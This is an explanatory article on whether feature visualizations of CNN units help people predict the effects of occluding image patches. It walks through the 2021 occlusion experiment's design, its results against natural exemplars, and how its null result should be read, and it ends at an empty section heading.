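# Do feature visualizations help people predict how changing an image affects a neural network unit?

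## What are feature visualizations supposed to tell people about causes?

A feature visualization is a synthetic image that a computer optimises, pixel by pixel, until it strongly activates one part of an image-recognition neural network. Researchers use these images to work out what the parts of a network respond to. Some also claim that the images show what causes a part to respond, while ordinary photographs show only what tends to be present when it does. If they are right, people who have seen these images should be able to predict what happens inside the network when someone alters a photograph, for instance by covering a piece of it.

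### Units and activations

The networks discussed here are convolutional neural networks, which process an image in a series of layers. Each layer consists of channels. A channel applies one small filter at every position of its input, producing a grid of numbers with high values where the input matches the filter's pattern. A *unit* is either one channel, with its grid averaged into a single number, or one class score in the output layer, such as the score for "bell pepper". The unit's *activation* is the number it outputs for a given image.

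Training determines what each unit in the middle of a network responds to, so researchers have to find out afterwards. The obvious method is to run many photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate the unit most, called its natural exemplars. Neuroscientists have long worked this way. In the 1950s, Hubel and Wiesel showed a cat various images while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that fired for edges at a particular orientation.

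But photographs are ambiguous evidence of what a unit responds to. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) describe a unit for which the photograph that activates it most shows a bird on a tree branch. It is unclear from this photograph whether the unit responds to the bird or the branch, and the collection may not contain a photograph that would resolve the question.

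### How activation maximisation works

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, searched the space of possible images, not just existing pictures, for one that activates a unit as strongly as possible. They called this technique activation maximisation.

The search starts from random pixels. The computer calculates the gradient of the activation with respect to the image, which is one number per pixel: how fast the activation would rise if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then nudges every pixel in the direction that raises the activation, recalculates the gradient for the new image, and repeats. In symbols,

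x_{t+1} = x_t + ε · ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t

where x_t is the image after t steps, a(x) is the unit's activation for image x, and ε is the size of the step. Training a network uses nearly the same procedure the other way round. In training, the images stay fixed and the network's weights change; here the weights stay frozen and the image changes.

Erhan and colleagues used small networks trained on 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. After each step of the search, they rescaled the image to match the dataset's average overall intensity, so that the search could not increase the unit's activation simply by making the pixels more extreme. To their surprise, nine random starts mostly led to roughly the same pattern.

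On larger networks the bare recipe goes wrong. It finds images that activate the unit very strongly and look like nothing at all. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) reports that direct optimisation of a class probability quickly reached more than 99.99% confidence on unrecognisable images. The space of possible images is enormous, photographs occupy a tiny corner of it, and a search that cares only about activation has no reason to stay in that corner. Researchers therefore add a *regulariser*, a penalty on images that do not look natural:

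x* = argmax_x [ a(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x* is the finished visualization, R(x) is the penalty, and λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to the activation. If λ is zero, the formula returns the noise, and if it is very large, the unit has little effect on the image.

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) introduced the first regularised version for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its penalty, R(x), was the sum of the squared pixel values. Later versions penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, which are large in noise and mostly small in photographs. Other methods blur the image slightly at every step.

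The visualizations at the centre of the debate about causes come from *Feature Visualization*, in which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) used the network GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. Before each of 2,560 optimisation steps, they randomly shifted the image by a few pixels, rotated it by up to five degrees and rescaled it by up to five per cent. These changes disrupt patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, so such patterns cannot build up. They also optimised the image in a different coordinate system, based on spatial frequencies and decorrelated colours, in which fine-grained noise grows more slowly. The formula above describes this method only loosely, because the method has no separate penalty term, but the purpose is the same.

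### The claim about causes

Looking up the photographs that most strongly activate a unit is simpler than generating an image by optimisation, but Olah and colleagues say that optimisation "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes".

Feature visualizations are supposed to show what drives a unit without the things that merely appear alongside it. Some things usually occur together in photographs, such as birds and branches or boats and water, so the photographs that activate a unit most will contain both what drives it and whatever usually accompanies that. The optimiser that makes a feature visualization changes a pixel only because the change raises the activation. Anything that doesn't affect the activation has no gradient, so the optimiser wouldn't add it.

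Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, illustrate the claim with two hypothetical units, one that responds to dog eyes and one that responds to whole dog faces. Dog eyes nearly always appear in dog faces, so the strongest photographs for both units will show dog faces, and a person comparing the two sets may see no difference. The synthetic images should differ, because the optimiser should produce only eyes for the eye unit, perhaps a whole field of them, but include the snout and ears for the face unit.

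The difference matters when someone alters a photograph. Covering the snout should barely change the eye unit's activation but should lower the face unit's. A person who has seen only photographs has little basis for predicting which will happen.

In at least one case, a visualization exposed a cause in this way. Nguyen and colleagues describe a system that writes captions for photographs. Researchers optimised images to make it produce the caption "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees with no birds in them. That suggested the branch was enough to trigger the word "bird". When they removed the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, the system still reported a bird. Feature visualizations are supposed to allow this sort of prediction, but this is a single striking example, it concerns a whole captioning system rather than one unit, and specialists drew the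 inference.

Olah and colleagues describe a trade-off in separating causes from correlations, and they arrange the methods along a spectrum of regularisation. Weak regularisation avoids misleading correlations but produces images very unlike the network's usual inputs. Strong regularisation produces realistic images but reintroduces the correlations. Dataset photographs are at the strongly regularised end of the spectrum. The argument for a causal reading is therefore strongest for weakly regularised images, which are also the hardest for people to interpret.

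### Reasons for doubt

Nobody can make sense of the picture without a regulariser, but even a moderate one makes the picture depend partly on the researchers' choice of regulariser. Offert (2017), in *"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability*, calls regularisation a "pre-interpretation" because it translates the network into natural-looking terms before any viewer starts interpreting. The problem is most acute when the regulariser is a neural network trained to generate realistic images. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, consider it impossible in that case to separate the studied network's contribution from the generator's.

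Images optimised for the "bell pepper" score show how this can affect causal predictions. They often contain several scattered fragments of pepper but no whole one. The network may have learned only local features, such as shiny green skin. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that, when an image is optimised pixel by pixel, adding another fragment may be easier than forming a whole pepper. If the first explanation is right, covering half of a real pepper should leave much of the response intact, but if the second is right, we can't predict the effect from these images.

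Even if the regulariser did no harm, a feature visualization would show only what maximises a unit's activation, not how the unit responds to other images. Suppose one unit adds 5 to its activation if it detects eyes and another 5 if it detects fur, while a second unit outputs 10 if it detects both and 0 otherwise. Both reach their maximum of 10 on an image with eyes and fur, so they could have identical visualizations. But covering the eyes in a photograph of a dog would reduce the first unit's activation to 5 and the second's to 0. From the beginning, Erhan and colleagues proposed the maximising pattern only as a possibly good "first-order representation" of what a unit does.

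Real units raise the same worry. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues point out that a method that shows only extremes may miss features that produce, say, 70% of the maximal activation. Some units also respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one that responds to two types of animal face and to car bodies. Someone shown only a single image of a cat-like face would not expect the unit to respond to cars.

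Viewers can also misread a visualization. Olah and colleagues discuss a unit whose simple visualization shows eyes and downward-curving edges, so a viewer might infer that it detects the tops of dogs' heads. They then optimised several images at once, with an extra term that pushed the images to differ. Some of the results had no eyes, and one had edges curving upwards. Fur texture turned out to be a better description of what the unit detects. Dataset photographs broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur.

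Someone who saw only the first image would have expected covering the eyes to matter a great deal, and would probably have been wrong. Natural photographs helped confirm the correction, which is a little awkward for the causal claim because they are supposedly the less causal evidence. The extra term does not fully solve the problem either. According to the same article, pushing the images to differ can make unrelated things, such as eyes, appear in them.

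These doubts describe ways feature visualizations could fail, but they don't establish that feature visualizations do fail. We can't find out how often these failures happen by looking at more attractive pictures.

### From a claim to a test

Testing the claim requires specifying what a person who knows a cause can do that others cannot. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) gives an answer that many researchers accept. Pearl sorts questions into a hierarchy of three levels. The lowest level is association, such as whether customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. The second is intervention, such as what happens to sales if the shop doubles the price. Observations alone, however many there are, cannot answer a question about an intervention, because the intervention changes the conditions under which they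 were collected. The highest level is counterfactual questions about a particular case, such as whether this headache would have gone away without the aspirin.

Pearl writes the first kind of quantity as P(y | x), the probability of y given that one *sees* x, and the second as P(y | do(x)), the probability of y given that one *makes* x happen. In the dog example, "Photographs with dog eyes in them activate this unit" is a statement about association, while "Covering the eyes will lower the activation" is about an intervention.

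Neural networks are also unusually easy to intervene on. Pearl remarks that nobody can rerun a drug trial on the same patients to see how they would have done without the drug. With a network, an experimenter can cover a patch of a photograph, run it through the network again, and measure the new activation, so every prediction can easily be checked.

In their 2021 occlusion study, Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that if feature visualizations convey causes, people who see them should be better at predicting the effects of interventions. Consistent failure to predict better would be strong evidence against the claim. But people might predict well without any help from the visualizations, because anyone can guess that covering a dog will matter more than covering the lawn behind it. A fair test therefore needs a comparison group that makes the same predictions without seeing any explanation.

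Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, had already proposed experiments for judging explanations by people's predictions. They complained that much of the field relied instead on some version of "you'll know it when you see it". In *forward simulation*, a person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also receives the output and must say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. The second test is closer to the causal claim because it involves a change to the input. Doshi-Velez and Kim also warned that an explanation can seem reasonable without matching the system's causal structure.

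Researchers were slow to adopt counterfactual simulation. Three years later, Hase and Bansal (2020) wrote in *Evaluating Explainable AI* that, to their knowledge, nobody had measured it for machine learning models. It has since spread well beyond vision. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies it to language models. A predictor guesses how a model will answer an altered question, first without an explanation and then with one, and the improvement measures how useful the explanation is.

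The task is hard to score in its original form because there are countless ways to alter a photograph, and untrained participants have no intuition for activation values. Experimental psychologists have a standard method for such situations, the *two-alternative forced choice*. The participant sees two options, exactly one of which is correct, and must pick one even when unsure. Blind guessing gives 50% accuracy on average, so the informative part of the scale runs from 50% to 100%.

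Scores on that scale are easy to overrate because guessing alone gives 50% on average. A participant who knows the answer in a fraction k of the trials and guesses in the rest has an expected accuracy of k + (1 − k)/2. A score of 75% then corresponds to knowing the answer in half the trials, and a score of 60% to knowing it in one trial out of five. Luck also affects scores in short experiments. Someone who guesses on all of 100 trials will usually get between 40 and 60 right.

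Borowski and colleagues used the forced choice for a version of forward simulation, with two different photographs as the options. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the format but used two copies of the same photograph, each with a different patch covered.

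## How does the occlusion-prediction experiment work?

In the 2021 study, a plain square covers part of each copy of a photograph. The hard part for the researchers was choosing photographs and square positions so that a good explanation would be as likely as possible to help.

### Choosing units and photographs

Zimmermann and colleagues used InceptionV1, the network that Olah and colleagues had visualised, with weights trained on ImageNet. Most of this network is a stack of nine blocks called Inception modules, which the researchers treated as nine layers. Each module processes its input in four parallel branches and then joins their outputs. The researchers tested 18 units, one chosen at random from each of two branches in every layer. One branch has filters that cover 3-by-3 areas of the input. The other is the pooling branch, which first keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

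The experiment uses 18 randomly selected units from an earlier experiment by Borowski and colleagues. Random selection matters because people tend to publish the more attractive feature visualizations. Eighteen units are a small sample of the more than 5,000 channels in these layers, but testing them all would have cost too much. The sample ranges from early layers, whose visualizations mostly show stripes, colours and textures, to late layers, where parts of objects appear.

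The researchers resized 599,552 ImageNet photographs, about half of the training set, and cropped each to 224 by 224 pixels. For each unit, they ran these photographs through the network and ranked them by activation. They chose the top 20 as the photographs to cover, one for each of 20 image sets, and used the next 180 as natural exemplars, nine per set. The 20 sets therefore used 200 different photographs, roughly the top 0.03% of the collection.

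To keep the sets comparable, the researchers used a procedure from Borowski and colleagues that divides the ranked photographs into bands of 20 and gives each set one photograph from every band. This prevents any set from getting all the strongest exemplars. The experiment used ten of the 20 sets for each of the 18 units, which gave 180 different photographs to cover.

The researchers chose such extreme photographs to help participants perform as well as possible. A photograph that activates a unit very strongly probably contains a clear instance of whatever the unit responds to, and covering that part should lower the activation a lot. A photograph that barely activates the unit may contain nothing worth covering. People who cannot predict the clearest cases are unlikely to do better on ordinary ones. However, success on the clearest cases is weaker evidence that people can predict ordinary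 ones, because almost all photographs lie outside the top 0.03%.

### Making a query pair

The square measures 90 by 90 pixels, which is 40% of the photograph's side and about 16% of its area. Its colour is the average of the pixels it hides, so a square over grass is a dull green. The researchers placed the square at every position, ran each covered copy through the network and recorded the unit's activation. If the square moved one pixel at a time, this produced 135 × 135 = 18,225 copies of each photograph. The researchers kept the copies with the highest and lowest activations.

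Write O(x, p) for photograph x with the square at position p, and a(·) for the unit's activation. The two positions are

p_max = argmax_p a(O(x, p))

p_min = argmin_p a(O(x, p))

where argmax_p means the position that gives the highest activation and argmin_p the position that gives the lowest. The query images are x_max = O(x, p_max) and x_min = O(x, p_min), and x_max is always the correct answer. In x_min, the square hides the part of the photograph that the unit depends on most, as far as one square of this size can isolate it. In x_max, it hides something that contributes little. The two squares may overlap, since the computer looks for each position separately.

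Zimmermann and colleagues describe the participant's task both as picking the copy with the higher activation and as picking the square that changes the activation less. These descriptions give the same answer if both squares lower the activation. They can give different answers if a square raises it, which sometimes happens because the square hides something that was lowering the activation. For example, if one square raised the activation from 10 to 13 and the other lowered it to 9, the copy with the higher activation would also have the larger change. Under the formula, the correct answer in such cases is the copy with the higher activation.

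How far apart the two copies are varies from one photograph to the next. The *relative activation difference* measures this:

d = [a(x_max) − a(x_min)] / a(x)

Dividing by the unit's activation on the uncovered photograph makes the numbers comparable between units, because one unit's activations may be several times as large as another's.

In an invented example, a photograph of a dog on a lawn gives a unit an activation of 10. The activation is 9.5 when the square covers a corner of the lawn and 4 when it covers the dog's head. The relative activation difference is (9.5 − 4)/10 = 0.55, so moving the square from the lawn to the head lowers the activation by 55% of its original value. If the activation with the head covered were 9 instead, the difference would be only 0.05. The researchers count both trials equally when they calculate accuracy, although the participant in the second trial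 has to predict a very small difference.

Even among these extreme photographs, the relative activation difference varied widely, and the scale of the study's plots runs to 1.4. Values above 1 are possible because the researchers, following Borowski and colleagues, measured each unit's activation before the network replaces negative numbers with zero, so a covered copy can have a negative activation. For example, if the dog photograph's covered copies had activations of 9.5 and −2, its relative activation difference would be 1.15.

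Zimmermann and colleagues also checked for two ways these images could have spoiled the test. First, if the natural exemplars usually had the same ImageNet label as the covered photograph, participants could have just recognised the category and kept the labelled object visible. The overlap in labels was low. Second, covering part of a photograph with a square might make it so unusual that the network no longer behaves as it does on ordinary photographs. The network's five most probable labels before and after covering agreed for 97.8% of the images. This is some reassurance about the network's final output, but a unit in the middle of the network could react unusually to a square without changing those labels.

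### What the participant sees

Nine reference images appear on the left of the screen. The uncovered photograph is at the top right, with the two covered copies below it, so the participant can see what each square hides. Under each copy are the numbers 1 to 3, from "not confident" to "very confident". The participant clicks one number to give both their choice of copy and their confidence in it. The researchers also recorded how long each answer took.

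Suppose the nine references for the dog photograph are feature visualizations full of eyes and fur. The participant has to work out what the references have in common and then pick the copy of the photograph that still shows more of it, which here is the copy with the lawn covered. The participant doesn't need to estimate either copy's activation. On their project page, Zimmermann and colleagues describe the task as choosing the copy that contains as much as possible of whatever seems important given the references.

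Common sense is enough to solve this trial. The researchers built a better example for the instructions. They picked a unit whose feature visualizations show fairly clear bird-like shapes, found a photograph of a bird, a dog and some water, and placed one square on the bird and one on the dog by hand. Both animals are prominent, so participants can't work out the answer from the photograph alone. Someone who has noticed the bird shapes will choose the copy in which the dog is covered. The real trials are often less clear, because the squares sit wherever the activations were highest and lowest, which may not be on a recognisable object, and the references may show nothing that a participant could name.

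The instructions do not mention units or activations because the researchers did not assume knowledge of machine learning. They tell participants that a machine "favored" certain images and ask which of the two copies it would favor more. Borowski and colleagues had used similar wording for the lay participants in their laboratory, referring to a computer program's "favorite images."

### The five conditions

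The researchers used the same query pairs in five conditions that differed only in the reference images, so they could compare accuracy on identical questions.

In the synthetic condition, participants saw nine feature visualizations of the unit, made using Olah and colleagues' method with the extra term that pushes the images to differ from each other. If the causal claim is right, participants should be most accurate in this condition.

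In the natural condition, participants saw nine natural exemplars instead of feature visualizations. Comparing the two conditions tests the claim most directly, because the claim implies that people who rely on photographs should sometimes keep the wrong part of the picture visible, such as the branch when the unit responds to the bird.

The two kinds of reference image differ in how strongly they activate a unit, as well as in realism. Borowski and colleagues found that feature visualizations nearly always activate a unit about ten times as strongly as the best photographs do. They tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimisation once the synthetic image activated the unit as strongly as a photograph, but the resulting images had little colour contrast and hardly resembled anything meaningful. Zimmermann and colleagues used the fully optimised images, as researchers normally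 do, which presumably gives the method its best chance.

For the mixed condition, the researchers combined the five strongest natural exemplars with four feature visualizations. People who study networks often look at both together, and the researchers hoped participants would benefit from the precision of the synthetic images and from easily recognisable photographs. The total stayed at nine images, so any improvement would have to come from the combination and not from extra images.

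The blurred condition used the natural exemplars again, but blurred everything except one patch of 90 by 90 pixels, placed where it gave the highest activation. The blur was strong enough to hide details while leaving a general impression of the scene. These images are roughly the reverse of the query images, in which one patch is hidden and everything else is clear. The blur was meant to show people which part of the photograph matters, so they should do better in this condition if their difficulty with ordinary exemplars is not knowing where to look.

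In the no-reference condition, participants saw only the photograph and its two covered copies. Their accuracy is the baseline for measuring how much an explanation helps. Crowdworkers who saw feature visualizations averaged 67%, only 7 percentage points above the 60% average of those who saw no references.

None of the conditions included reference images that activate the unit especially weakly. In an earlier experiment with a related task, Borowski and colleagues found that accuracy tended to be higher when participants could compare such images with strongly activating ones.

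### Recruiting and training participants

Zimmermann and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay. They collected usable data from 50 people per condition, each of whom took part in only one condition. Five people answered each of the ten image sets. Each set contains one photograph for each of the 18 units, so participants judged every unit once and could not learn about a unit over several trials.

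In this *between-participant* design, each participant sees only one condition, whereas in the earlier laboratory experiments every participant went through all the conditions being compared. Testing the same people in every condition cancels out differences in ability and requires fewer participants. Borowski and colleagues used 10 in one experiment and 23 in another. Zimmermann and colleagues gave up these advantages so that other researchers could later add a new kind of explanation by recruiting one more group, without repeating the old ones. The design also keeps each session short and lets all conditions use the same photographs without anybody seeing one twice.

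Fifty people with 18 trials each give 900 answers per condition. If the answers were independent, the margin of error on a condition's accuracy would be a little over three percentage points either way, and two conditions would have to differ by about five points before luck became an unlikely explanation. The experiment could detect a substantial advantage for feature visualizations, but it could easily miss an advantage of two points.

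A session began with the bird-and-dog example, which the instructions explained at length. Participants then did practice trials in blocks of four, drawn from a pool of ten that the two first authors had picked because they were easy. After each practice trial, participants learned whether they were right. Participants with reference images had to repeat the practice until they got a whole block correct. This requirement did not apply in the no-reference condition, where participants could not work out the answer with certainty.

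The 18 main trials followed in random order, without feedback. The researchers mixed in three *catch trials* with obvious answers to identify people who were not paying attention. When references were on the screen, the catch trials used an especially easy unit. In the no-reference condition, the researchers replaced the wrong answer with a covered image belonging to another unit, so that it no longer matched the photograph above it.

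The correct copy appeared on the left or right at random. After every trial, participants had to click a "Continue" button in the middle of the screen, which returned the mouse to the centre and removed any bias towards the side they had just chosen.

A session took about six and a half minutes on average with references and three and a half without. The researchers aimed to pay $15 an hour, which came to $1.95 per session with references and $0.70 without. They paid everyone who finished, including people whose data they later excluded. They accepted workers only from six mainly English-speaking countries so that participants would be more likely to understand the instructions.

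### Exclusion rules

Online participants may click at random to get paid quickly, which pushes accuracy in every condition towards 50%. If enough people did this, the conditions would look alike even if the explanations differed greatly. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore fixed five checks before collecting data, and used answers only from participants who passed all five.

| Check | With reference images | Without reference images |
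|---|---|---|
| Practice | One perfect block within five attempts | Not required |
| Catch trials | At least two of three correct | At least two of three correct |
| Varied answers | At least one answer on the less-used side | At least one answer on the less-used side |
| Time on the instructions | At least 20 seconds | At least 15 seconds |
| Time for the whole session | 90 to 900 seconds | 40 to 900 seconds |

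When someone failed, the researchers offered the same session to another worker, up to a limit of three postings.

The checks are stricter for people with references, which could affect the comparison. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of getting a block of four practice trials right, so about a 28% chance of doing so within five attempts, and a 50% chance of getting at least two of the three catch trials right. About 14% of guessers would therefore pass both checks in the conditions with references, or somewhat more if people remember the answers to repeated practice trials. The no-reference condition has only the second of these checks, so half of guessers would pass. The other three checks wouldn't exclude a guesser who takes enough time and picks each side some of the time.

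More guessers may therefore have remained in the no-reference group and lowered its accuracy. The practice requirement may also have selected people who are better at such puzzles. Both effects would make reference images look more helpful than they are. Neither should much affect the comparison between feature visualizations and natural exemplars, because those two groups faced identical checks.

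Another reason the researchers trusted online data was that it reproduced an earlier laboratory result. They reran a task from Borowski and colleagues, in which people choose between two different photographs, with 130 Mechanical Turk workers in each of two conditions. Natural exemplars again helped people more than feature visualizations did.

### The authors as participants

The two first authors, Zimmermann and Borowski, also did the task. They answered all ten image sets in all five conditions, giving 360 main-trial answers per condition. They wanted to estimate an upper limit for human performance, since nobody could understand the task better or take it more seriously. If crowdworkers did badly only because they were confused or bored, the two authors should do far better.

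This part of the study avoids the problem with the exclusion rules, because the same two authors produced the answers in every condition. A different weakness is that they saw the same photographs repeatedly. They first marked which copy hid more of the main object in each photograph, for a separate analysis. They then did the no-reference condition, followed by the synthetic and natural conditions, which the two did in opposite orders. The mixed condition came next and the blurred one last, when they were seeing each query pair for the sixth time.

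Doing the no-reference condition first was sensible, because the authors could not yet have picked up hints from the references. But any benefit from familiarity then went to the conditions with references. The lack of feedback in the main trials limits how much the authors could have learned from repetition, and swapping the order of the synthetic and natural conditions keeps the comparison between those two reasonably fair.

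## How much do feature visualizations help, and do they beat natural images?

Feature visualizations helped people a little, and natural exemplars helped just as much. Zimmermann and colleagues report these averages for the 50 crowdworkers in each condition and for the two authors:

| Reference images | Crowdworkers' accuracy | Authors' accuracy | Crowdworkers' time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature visualizations | 67 ± 4% | 69 ± 5% | 7.1 s |
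| Natural exemplars | 67 ± 3% | 73 ± 3% | 6.1 s |
| Mixed | 67 ± 3% | 68 ± 4% | 7.8 s |
| Blurred | 66 ± 3% | 70 ± 4% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60 ± 3% | 62 ± 3% | 3.9 s |

Each range extends two standard errors on either side of the average. A standard error is how much an average would typically shift by chance if the researchers repeated the experiment, so the true value probably lies within the range. The paper's abstract gives 68 ± 4% for crowdworkers with feature visualizations, but the body gives 67%.

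The researchers compared the groups using the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks two groups' scores together to check whether one group's scores tend to be higher. Only the no-reference group differed significantly from all the others (p < 0.05, meaning that chance alone would produce such a large difference less than one time in twenty). Crowdworkers with feature visualizations were not significantly more accurate than those with any other kind of reference.

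### The size of the gain

Someone guessing would get 9 of the 18 main trials right on average. Crowdworkers without references got about 10.8 right, and those with feature visualizations got about 12.1. The nine synthetic images per unit therefore helped a typical participant get about 1.3 more trials right.

People were right 60% of the time without reference images and 67% of the time with feature visualizations. That gain is a little under a fifth of the 40 points between the no-reference group and a perfect score (exactly a fifth with the abstract's figure of 68%). If people either know an answer or guess it, they would know it in 20% of trials without references and 34% with feature visualizations. The visualizations would then supply the answer in about one trial in seven, and people would still be guessing in about two thirds of trials. Simple rules that ignore the references score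 up to 63%, so people could achieve some of the 67% without any explanation of the unit.

The gain is also uncertain. The standard errors are about 2 points for the feature visualization group and 1.5 for the no-reference group. For two separate groups of people, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the squares:

√(2² + 1.5²) = 2.5 points

The true gain is between 2 and 12 points, allowing two standard errors either way. The evidence that reference images of some kind help is stronger, because it comes from four groups. Together they averaged just under 67%, and their advantage over the no-reference group is roughly 3 to 10 points, again allowing two standard errors.

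### What the null result permits

The feature visualization and natural groups both averaged 67%, but this doesn't show that the two kinds of image are equally useful. *Saying 'no' with confidence* (Halsey, 2025) explains that a conventional significance test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no difference, but never for it. A non-significant result may mean that there is no difference, or that the experiment was too small to detect one.

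Calculated from the published error bars, the standard error of the difference between these two groups is again about 2.5 points, so the true difference could be anywhere from 5 points in favour of natural exemplars to 5 points in favour of feature visualizations. This is a rough estimate from rounded numbers, and it covers only these 18 units. Both groups judged the same photographs, so comparing their answers photograph by photograph might narrow the range a little.

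The whole benefit of seeing feature visualizations was only seven points, so five points is not negligible. This experiment cannot rule out a true advantage of four points over natural exemplars, which would be more than half of that benefit.

The experiment can exclude a large advantage for feature visualizations over photographs. Suppose that in one trial out of five, feature visualizations revealed the answer while photographs left people guessing. That would raise accuracy by 10 points, and an experiment of this size would detect the difference about 98% of the time. If this happened in one trial out of ten, the advantage would be 5 points, and the experiment would detect it about half the time. The result is therefore strong evidence against the idea that photographs often mislead people about causes while synthetic images correct them, but much weaker evidence about whether this happens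 occasionally.

Showing that two conditions are practically equal requires a different procedure. In *Equivalence Tests*, Lakens (2017) describes one in which researchers first choose a margin, the smallest difference they would care about, and then test whether they can reject differences at least that large in both directions. Choosing the margin is the main difficulty, according to *Replication of null results*, a paper on judging evidence that an effect is absent. Zimmermann and colleagues did not set a margin.

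Applied to their averages, the procedure checks whether a slightly narrower interval, about 4 points either side of the observed difference, fits inside the margin. The two groups would just pass as equivalent with a margin of 5 points but fail with a margin of 3. The one-point discrepancy between the abstract and the body of the paper also affects the result. With 68% for feature visualizations, the interval runs from −3 to just over +5, so the groups would narrowly fail even with the wider margin. In any case, 5 points is a large difference to treat as unimportant when the total gain is 7.

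A larger experiment could settle the matter. Zimmermann and colleagues used a statistical calculation to choose the number of participants when they repeated their earlier matching task online, but they describe no such calculation for the occlusion task. They would have needed about 600 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference. At $1.95 per person, two groups of that size would cost about $2,300, plus payments to replace people who fail the checks. That would be feasible, since the researchers spent $1,989 on participants for all their experiments, including pilots.

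The researchers' wording is mostly careful. Their abstract reports "no evidence" that feature visualizations give people a better causal understanding than simple alternatives. Their closing paragraph goes further and concludes that the method does not provide causal understanding beyond what much simpler baselines offer. The research group's later summary of this experiment and the matching one, on the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Mechanistic Interpretability* page, similarly concludes that feature visualization "does not convey more information to humans than simple baselines". For the occlusion task, that treats a failure to find an advantage as a finding that there is none. Borowski (2022), in *Toward Understanding Visual Perception in Machines with Human Psychophysics*, a doctoral thesis that includes both experiments, stays closer to the results. It concludes that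 feature visualizations help people, and that other images, such as natural exemplars, are also useful and sometimes more so.

### Why combining or highlighting images did not help

People in the mixed condition, who saw both photographs and synthetic images, again averaged 67%. If the two kinds of image gave people different information about a unit, this group should have done better than people who saw only one kind, which would have revealed an advantage that the direct comparison missed.

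Perhaps the two kinds of image convey much the same information. Another possibility is that participants relied on the photographs, which are easier to recognise and made up five of the nine references. A measure of agreement called Cohen's kappa gives some support to the second explanation. It compares how often two people choose the same answer with how often they would do so by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

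Here p_o is the observed proportion of matching answers and p_e is the proportion expected by chance, which is about a half in this task. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Participants in the mixed group agreed with the natural group almost as much (0.30) as participants in the natural group agreed with each other (0.33). Both groups agreed less with the feature visualization group (0.22 in each case). Adding four synthetic images to five photographs therefore seems to have changed people's choices little, but this is only suggestive because participants in the feature visualization group did not agree much with anyone.

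More surprisingly, participants averaged just 66% in the blurred condition, even though it left only the most important patch of each photograph sharp. They also spent longer on these trials than on any others.

One explanation is that people knew where to look but not what to look for. A sharp patch showing a dog's face contains eyes, a snout and fur, and the unit may respond to any of them. Someone who picks the wrong feature may keep the wrong part of the next photograph visible. Blurring also removes context that might have helped people recognise what was in the patch. The result makes it unlikely that people did badly with ordinary exemplars mainly because they looked at the wrong part, but it doesn't show that knowing the location is useless.

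In some trials the two covered copies have nearly the same activation, and perhaps no references could help anyone choose between them. This could also explain why the scores are so similar, because such trials push every condition towards the same accuracy. If half the trials were impossible, for example, a ten-point advantage on the other half would shrink to five points overall. Even the authors never averaged more than 73% in any condition.

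### Were the participants careless?

Bored or confused participants could also make the conditions look alike, and Mechanical Turk workers do not have the best reputation for attentiveness. In a more recent comparison of survey platforms, *Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research*, they passed an average of 2.28 out of three attention checks, while Prolific participants passed 2.79.

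Zimmermann and colleagues give several reasons to believe that their participants tried. A few participants wrote comments such as "I did my best", but this is weak evidence. Response times are more informative. Participants took about four seconds per trial without references and six to nine seconds with them, which is what we'd expect if they were looking at the references. Someone clicking at random would have no reason to slow down when there were more images on the screen.

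The catch trials and the practice requirement probably removed most guessers from the groups with references. The researchers tested 323 crowdworkers and analyzed data from 250, so 73 were left out. Suppose that all 73 were guessers, that guessers were equally common in every condition, and that they passed the checks at the rates calculated earlier, about 14% with references and 50% without. Then only about one in twenty of the remaining participants with references would be a guesser. That would shrink a real ten-point advantage to nine and a half points, which is far too small a change to hide it.

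Participants agreed with each other less when they saw feature visualizations than when they saw natural exemplars or no references. Kappa, which would be about 0 if everyone guessed, was 0.33 with natural exemplars and 0.28 with no references, so these participants were responding to something in the images. With feature visualizations it was only 0.14, equivalent to choosing the same copy in about 57% of trials. Two people who are each right 67% of the time and make their mistakes independently would have a kappa of about 0.12, so the agreement in this group adds almost nothing to what its accuracy already shows. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people interpret natural images more consistently because they are more familiar with them. That seems plausible, and it would mean that the same feature visualizations gave different people different ideas of what the unit responds to.

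The authors' own answers are the best evidence that carelessness among the crowdworkers did not hide an advantage for feature visualizations. Despite their expertise, the authors beat the crowdworkers by only one to six points, and they averaged 69% with feature visualizations and 73% with natural exemplars. By the same rough method as before, the true difference for them lies between about 10 points in favour of natural exemplars and 2 points in favour of feature visualizations.

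Two people are a tiny sample. They also knew which kind of reference they were looking at, and they had already published the finding that natural exemplars work better in the matching task. They may have expected the same result here, although it is hard to see how that alone would make them pick the wrong square. This objection doesn't apply to the crowdworkers, whose scores could reveal a large difference between the two kinds of image. In the online version of the matching task, they scored 84% with natural exemplars and 65% with feature visualizations.

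### Were the groups comparable?

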